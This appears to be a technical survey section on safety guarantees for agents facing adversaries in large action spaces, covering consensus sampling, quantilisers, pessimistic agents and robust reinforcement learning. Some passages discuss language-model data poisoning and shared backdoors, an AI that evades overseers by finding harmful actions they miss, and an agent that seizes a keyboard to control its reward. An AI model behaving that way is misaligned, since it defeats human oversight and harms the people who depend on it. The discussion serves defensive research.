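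Another way to avoid abstaining is to look for agreement one token at a time. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate copy of a language model on data from each of several suppliers, some of whom may have poisoned their data. At each step, they give every next token the lowest probability that any copy gives it, then rescale the results to add up to 1. They then train a new model on the resulting texts, so users need to run only one model.

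Taking the minimum works better here than an average. Suppose one of two copies has learned to use a certain word four times as often as before, and the other has not changed. The ordinary average makes the word 2.5 times as likely, and the geometric mean makes it at least twice as likely. Before rescaling, the minimum leaves the word at its old probability. Narang and colleagues tested the method with planted phrases, hidden preferences for certain animals, and bad medical advice. The method suppressed these effects and kept the skills that all the suppliers' data taught. One variant accepts a word that only some of the copies support, and another counts different words with the same meaning as agreement. The approach assumes that more suppliers teach the useful skill than any one harmful effect.

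However, the rescaling weakens the guarantee. If the copies overlap by 90% at every step, rescaling can multiply the probability of a text by 1/0.9 for each token, or by about 38,000 over 100 tokens. A method that compares whole texts would usually abstain in such a case, but this one keeps generating text.

### Agreement between similar advisers

The guarantee of consensus sampling assumes that some of the models are safe, and agreement does not prove this. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compares several lines of reasoning within a single language model. The model's answer was typically wrong 40% to 70% of the time when these lines disagreed, and generally less than 15% of the time when they were unanimous. Unanimity therefore makes an answer much more credible, but an error rate near 15% is far above the one in a billion that consensus sampling needs.

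*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests agreement between medical language models by showing them evidence against their shared answer. The models abandoned a wrong answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and a correct one in 3.3% to 5.5%. The challenge therefore helps identify shared errors, but the models kept at least 73% of their wrong answers.

Designers can make shared errors less likely by choosing models trained by different groups with different methods, although the outputs of models that differ more tend to overlap less, so consensus sampling will abstain more often. The outputs of copies of one model overlap completely, but the copies can all carry the same backdoor.

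## What can be guaranteed when the adversary's power is limited

Most of the guarantees so far hold against an adversary who may choose any state on the list. Real disturbances are usually weaker. A machine carries out the wrong command only occasionally, and a gust of wind moves a drone by only a metre or so. Limits like these can restore a useful guarantee in a large action space, but only some of them make the guarantee independent of the size of the space.

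### An adversary who acts only some of the time

Suppose the agent knows the payoff u(a) of every action, but with probability ε an adversary replaces the chosen action with another. The expected payoff is then at least

(1 − ε) · u(a) + ε · min_b u(b)

The formula includes the worst payoff in the space but not the number of actions. A larger space can still lower the guarantee because it can contain a worse action, and this makes it more important whether faults are random or hostile. Suppose the right label on a medicine has a payoff of 1, and a faulty printer replaces it 1% of the time. If the only other label has a payoff of −1, the guarantee is 0.98. If there are a million labels and one has a payoff of −1,000 because it would poison patients, the guarantee is −9.01. A printer that picks a label at random when it fails would print the deadly one only once in 100 million attempts, which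 would lower the average payoff by 0.00001.

In a single decision, the agent should choose the same action as without the adversary, because the second term does not depend on a. Over many steps the best choice can change, because each action affects how bad the worst action will be later. A hiker who takes a wrong step 1% of the time should avoid a path along a cliff edge, even if it is shorter, because the chance of at least one wrong step in 100 is 63%.

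Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained simulated robots against such an adversary. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In one version, the adversary takes over with probability α, like someone who suddenly pushes the robot. In the other, the robot carries out a blend of its own action a and the adversary's action b,

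(1 − α) · a + α · b

which resembles a constant force, such as extra weight.

A robot that faces takeovers does not need to randomise, because the adversary's action replaces the robot's own and the robot gains nothing by hiding its choice. Randomising can help when the two actions are blended. Suppose a boat has to pass a rock in the middle of a river. Its position runs from −1 to 1, its payoff is its distance from the rock at 0, and α is 0.1. If the boat always steers for the same bank, the adversary can use the current to push it towards the rock, and the payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the boat picks a bank by tossing a coin, and the adversary has to set the current before seeing the result, the expected payoff is 0.9, because a push towards the rock on one side is an equal push away from it on the other.

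In most tasks Tessler and colleagues tried, both versions of the training made robots cope better with changes in weight and with random disturbances. Performance often improved even without disturbances. The takeover version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for that task. The guarantees don't cover the neural networks in these experiments, because the proofs assume exact calculation.

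*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave the takeover version an algorithm with regret that grows at the best possible rate. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) cites two other successors that change the kind of disturbance. GRAD (2024) trains agents against disturbances that are linked over time, and MARTA (2025) trains teams of agents against faults that switch on and off.

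### An adversary who can move an action a short way

If the adversary may shift the action by a distance of at most δ and the payoff is Lipschitz with constant L, the loss is at most

L · δ

The bound does not depend on the number of dials, as long as δ limits the total (Euclidean) shift. If the adversary can instead move each of d dials by δ, the total shift can reach δ√d, and the loss can reach L · δ√d. With 1,000 dials and a shift of 0.01 on each, the loss can reach about 0.32 · L.

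Random errors do much less damage than adversarial errors of the same length. In d dimensions, a random shift of length δ typically moves the action by only about δ/√d in any particular direction, because the shift is spread across all d dimensions. An adversary can put the full length δ in the most damaging direction.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on image classifiers, describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs by a distance of up to 30. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Alterations chosen to mislead a classifier also changed what people thought they saw, but random alterations of the same size had no effect. Each photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a random shift of 30 typically moves it by less than 0.1 in any given direction.

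### Pass-or-fail payoffs in high dimensions

A payoff that is either 1 or 0 has no useful Lipschitz constant, so the agent has to stay more than δ away from every action that fails. This becomes difficult in high dimensions because of concentration of measure.

Let the actions be the points on the surface of a sphere with radius 1 in d dimensions, and suppose that half of them fail. By an inequality due to Paul Lévy, a failure set of this size has the fewest points close to it when it is a hemisphere. A point is then farther than δ from the failure set, measured along the surface, only if it lies more than sin δ above the equator. The share of such points is at most

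e^(−d · sin²δ / 2)

For d = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.7%, and the exact share is about 0.08%. So nearly every action lies within 0.1 of one that fails, even though the poles are 3.14 apart.

| Dimensions | Share of actions that fail or lie within 0.1 of one that does |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.92% |

In high dimensions, almost the whole surface of a unit sphere is close to the equator, wherever one draws it. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so with 1,000 coordinates, each one is typically about 0.03 in size, including the height above the equator.

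An agent that knows where the failures are can still be safe. If they fill the southern hemisphere, the north pole is at least 1.57 from all of them. If they are scattered over the sphere, there may be no safe point. An agent that picks an acceptable action without considering how close the failures are will almost certainly be within the adversary's reach.

Even if only one action in ten million fails on the 1,000-dimensional sphere, at least half of all actions lie within 0.17 of a failure. Ten million random tests would miss every failure 37% of the time. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a similar result for inputs instead of actions. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on ten million random points, but the shape of its boundary showed that it would misclassify some points on the spheres.

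Payoffs with Lipschitz constant L also concentrate around their median. On the 1,000-dimensional unit sphere, at least 99.8% of actions have a payoff within 0.1 · L of the median. An adversary who shifts the action slightly does little damage, but an agent that tries actions at random also finds little improvement.

Training against hostile shifts can help. According to the same essay, Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to minimise its worst loss over all small changes to each image. It stayed accurate until the changes were large enough to change the digit itself, for instance by erasing part of the loop of a 9. One commenter objected that this method requires a list of the adversary's possible attacks and correct labels for the results. Both may be unavailable when the adversary is a capable AI system that can do far more than alter pixels.

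### Staying near a trusted distribution

An agent may trust some source of actions, such as a record of what people have done in the same situation. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under this base distribution. If people rarely cause harm in such situations, the expected harm under D is small, even if nobody can say which actions are harmful.

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action gives up this protection, because the score may leave out something that matters. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute MIRI, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. The paper it announced, *Quantilizers* by MIRI's Jessica Taylor, proposes a compromise. A quantiliser ranks the actions by score and draws at random from the best fraction q of D. If q is 1, it imitates D, and as q approaches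 0, it becomes an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

The draw gives no action a probability above D(a)/q, because it discards a share 1 − q of the base distribution and scales up the rest by 1/q. Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative, and let Q(a) be the quantiliser's probability of choosing a. Then

Σₐ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) · c(a)

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If people cause a crash once in a million trades, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, and nobody has to define a crash beforehand.

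The quantiliser is also the best strategy against an adversary who can choose any harm function whose average under D is at most C. Against a mixed strategy p, this adversary does best by placing all the harm on the action with the highest ratio p(a)/D(a), which makes the expected harm C times that ratio. To keep the expected harm to at most C/q, an agent must therefore keep p(a) to at most D(a)/q for every action. Of all the strategies that do so, the quantiliser has the highest expected score, because it puts as much probability as this limit allows on the best-scoring actions.

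This limit is stricter than a limit on KL divergence, which constrains only an average over actions. Under a KL penalty, a divergence of 0.006 was enough to raise the probability of a useless output from one in a million to one in a thousand. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can raise it to at most one in 10,000, although its divergence from D may be as high as 4.6.

The size of the action space affects how useful the quantiliser is, but the quality of the base distribution D matters more. Suppose D is uniform over a million actions and only one succeeds. With q = 0.01, the agent draws from the 10,000 highest-scoring actions, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the one that succeeds. If D instead comes from people who succeed 1% of the time, and the score ranks their successes above their failures, the agent always succeeds at the same q.

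If there are too many actions to rank, the agent can draw N actions from D and take the one with the highest score. It can choose an action a only if it draws a at least once, which has a probability of at most N · D(a), so N = 100 gives the same bound as q = 0.01. But on the 1,000-dimensional sphere, the best of 100 uniformly random actions beats the median of a Lipschitz payoff by more than 0.1 · L at most 8% of the time.

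A factor of 100 is acceptable only if the base distribution is very safe. If people cause harm 1% of the time, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further, because an agent that draws from the best 1% at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence of ten actions up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. Ranking complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 100, but people may carry out good plans of that length so rarely that the best 1% doesn't contain one.

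### Minimax regret

An agent can also limit the adversary by changing what counts as a bad result. Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that an agent should minimise its largest possible regret instead of maximising its lowest possible payoff. In a single decision, the regret of action a in state s is the difference between the best payoff available in s and the payoff of a:

maxᵦ u(b, s) − u(a, s)

Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry.

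| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 8 | 2 |
| Millet | 3 | 6 |
| Sorghum | 0 | 10 |

If there is also a third state, in which locusts destroy every crop, the worst-case payoff of every crop is 0, and a farmer who judges by worst-case payoff has no reason to prefer one to another. The regret in a locust year is also 0 for every crop, so a farmer who minimises regret can ignore that state, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

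Minimax regret does not improve the guarantee when only one of many actions is right. If the best payoff is the same in every state, regret is a constant minus the payoff, so minimizing the largest regret gives the same mixed strategy as maximizing the worst-case payoff. With one good lot among n, the inspector should still choose uniformly at random, and the largest expected regret is 1 − 1/n.

Adding an action can even change the choice between the existing ones. If the farmer has no sorghum and picks a single crop, the largest regret is 4 for wheat and 5 for millet, so wheat is the better choice. Adding sorghum raises the best dry-year payoff to 10, which makes the largest regret 8 for wheat, 5 for millet and 8 for sorghum, so the farmer should switch from wheat to millet. A farmer who looks only at worst-case payoffs in wet and dry years would choose millet with or without sorghum. Minimax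 regret is a demanding standard in a large action space because some action would usually have been ideal in hindsight.

### Considering only plausible models

A far-fetched state does no damage if the agent may leave it off the list. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the agent's own beliefs decide which states to keep. Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive for any course of action. The agent gives each model a weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. It then proceeds as follows:

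1. It takes the models in order of weight until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It follows the plan for which this lowest reward is highest, or hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person.

The agent is more likely to ask the mentor when the mentor seems able to earn much more. It always asks when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

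The agent tends to avoid causing things that have never happened before. Let E be any such event, for instance a disaster that the designers do not know how to define. Consider a copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The evidence cannot distinguish the copy from the true model before E happens, so their weights keep the same ratio. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models that the agent considers, and every plan that leads straight to E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent never being the first to cause E is at least

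1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the true model's initial weight and c is the copy's weight relative to it. The number of actions does not appear. The proof does require the copy to be on the agent's list, which limits how hard it may be to compute whether E has happened.

The pessimism required can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w considerably, because the agent learns from what it sees. But a complicated event has a smaller c and needs an even higher β.

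At such levels, the agent also considers models in which harmless new events lead to disaster. In a large action space, almost every action is new in some respect, so without a mentor the agent may find every plan too risky. With a mentor, it sees that many courses of action turn out well and gives less weight to the models that predicted otherwise. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes.

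The agent also does not become a copy of the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. For any value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

A post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* explains the idea with two models that fit past rewards equally well. In one, the reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied. In the other, it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believed only the second might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both will satisfy the operators, who then press the right keys. The author doubts that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would ever do much better than people, and the calculation is far too large to carry out. A commenter remarked that such an agent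 would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests ways to make the agent less timid. Designers can make it pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is lying. They can also look for training methods that force harmful models to be more complicated, then lower β until only simpler models count. This might exclude, for example, a model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The post adds that an agent too cautious to act would fail gracefully, but that is true only where inaction is safe, and it was not safe for the hospital that needed its medicine.

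### An adversary who pays for information

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, limit how far the adversary can react to the agent's strategy. The environment has a habitual distribution q₀ over states, which it would follow if it knew nothing about the agent. It may depart from this habit, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between its new distribution and the old one. If U(p, s) is the agent's expected payoff in state s, the environment's best response is

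q(s) = q₀(s) · e^(k · U(p, s)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative k describes an adversary, who makes states that are good for the agent less likely. A positive k describes a friend. If k is 0, the environment doesn't react at all. As k falls towards minus infinity, information becomes free, and the environment turns into the adversary of the earlier sections.

Ortega and Legg illustrate this with a two-armed slot machine. The machine places a reward behind one arm, normally the first with a probability of 40% and the second with 60%. One player tosses a fair coin in every round to choose an arm. Another pulls each arm in half the rounds, following a fixed schedule that the machine may find out. Ortega and Legg's formula gives the following chances of a reward.

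| Machine | k | Coin | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Adversarial | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 50% | 13% |

If the player tosses a coin, the player's odds are the same whichever placement the machine chooses. A predictable player can do better when the machine is friendly, so a player who assumes the worst and tosses a coin gives up that chance.

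With many actions, the habit q₀ can matter much more than their number. Suppose a supplier usually puts the good unit in the first of a million lots, with a habitual probability of 90%, and k is −2. An inspector who always takes the first lot is then right with probability

0.9 · e⁻² / (0.9 · e⁻² + 0.1) ≈ 55%

and the result is the same for ten lots as for a million. Against an adversary with no such limit, the guarantee would be one in a million. The inspector has to know the supplier's habit and strength, however. If k is −10, always taking the first lot succeeds only 0.04% of the time.

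An agent may be able to estimate k from past rounds, but Ortega and Legg point out that this requires further assumptions, such as the environment's behaviour staying the same over time. They also show that the best action can depend on how easily the environment can alter each action's payoff. Among four arms with different averages and spreads, an agent facing an indifferent machine should mostly pull the one with the highest average. With a friendly machine, it should prefer an arm with a wider spread, because the machine can shift that arm's payoffs more easily.

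### An adversary who removes actions

Some adversaries can make an action unavailable, for example by disabling a motor or blocking a service, but cannot change what it does. If the agent knows the state and has m acceptable actions, the adversary has to remove all m to make it fail. If there are two actions and only one is acceptable, removing that one is enough. More generally, removing the best action reduces the agent's payoff to that of the best remaining one, so a large action space offers protection if it contains good substitutes.

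Kujur tested such an adversary in small versions of poker, the largest with a deck of 40 cards. The victim was a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. A second network learned by trial and error which action to remove at each of the victim's decision points, always leaving at least one. The victim continued to learn under these restrictions without being told about the adversary. For comparison, Kujur also removed actions at random.

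| Decision points | Reward with all actions | Random removal | Learned removal | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur takes the last column as evidence that the adversary's advantage grows with the complexity of the game, but almost all of the growth comes between the first and second games, where random removal became much less harmful and learned removal slightly more harmful. Kujur's ratios also compare final rewards. The ratios of how far each kind of removal lowered the reward are 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, so by that measure the advantage shrinks in the largest game. A straight line fitted to Kujur's four ratios against the logarithm of the number of decision points accounts for 62% of their variation. Kujur calls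 this an empirical trend, not a scaling law.

These games are large because a player can face many different situations. However, a player has at most three actions at each decision point in these poker games, and at most five in any of Kujur's experiments, so the results do not show how removal works in a large action space.

There is stronger evidence that targeting matters. In the smallest game in the table, with a simpler learner as the victim, removing actions at about 65 carefully chosen decision points led to a reward of −2.32, compared with −1.03 when the same number of points were picked at random. The adversary does the most damage at decision points that the victim reaches often and where the best action is much better than the alternative.

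Kujur ran an experiment on a five-by-five grid where a victim had to reach a goal while an opponent tried to intercept it. When Kujur always removed the move "up", the victim used other moves instead, and its reward stayed at about 0.7. An adversary that chose which move to remove at each position reduced the reward to −0.58.

Training with actions removed at random gave at most modest protection. In one comparison, it improved the victim's reward under attack from −2.45 to −1.82, and a variant with a fixed set of random restrictions did not help. Kujur suggests protecting the few decision points where a missing action would do the most harm, but the paper does not test this defence.

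### Does anything select for the worst case?

The limits so far describe how strong an adversary is, but often there is no adversary, only an unknown process that produces actions or outcomes. Let f be the share of harmful actions in a large space. If the process draws from the space uniformly at random, the chance of harm is f. A quantiliser with a uniform base raises that chance to at most f/q, and a free adversary is certain to cause harm whenever f is above zero. If f is one in a million and q = 0.01, the chance of harm is one in a million for the random process, at most one in 10,000 for the quantiliser, and 100% for the adversary. Whether a worst-case calculation is appropriate therefore depends on how strongly the process selects for harm.

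Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that AI safety researchers often blur this distinction. A misaligned AI system may search for a harmful action that its overseers will miss. Ten clever people checking its proposals will probably overlook something, and the system may find it even if harmful actions are rare. The training process that produced the system, by contrast, adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors and isn't aimed at producing a dangerous one. If some dangerous networks could pass through training, the risk depends on how rare they are. If half the networks that training might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about 50%.

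This objection does not show that training is safe. Dangerous networks might be common, and Shlegeris cites an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training can reach a deceptive system in more ways than it can reach a robustly aligned one. But showing that dangerous networks are common requires evidence of how often training produces them, which a single imaginable example does not provide.

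*Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a function that judges actions correctly virtually all the time may be safe on ordinary inputs but unsafe as the target of a powerful search. Even if nobody intends harm, the search looks for actions that score well, and some of these will be the function's rare mistakes.

Shlegeris also gives reasons for assuming the worst case even where nothing selects for harm. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. If no such method exists, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out by other means.

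Another reason is that unlikely failures add up. Shlegeris mentions a terrorist corrupting an AI system's training data after joining the team that labels it. He considers this improbable but thinks there may be a hundred scenarios that are about as plausible. If each of a hundred independent failures had a 1% probability, the chance of at least one would be 63%, so it can be worth ruling them out one by one.

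A final reason starts from Shlegeris's supposition that safety work changes the outcome most when success and failure are about equally likely. If so, people who think disaster is unlikely should prepare for worse conditions than they expect, and people who think it is likely should prepare for better ones, because their work would make little difference in the conditions they expect. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested treating when to believe that things will go badly and when to work on the cases where they do as separate questions.
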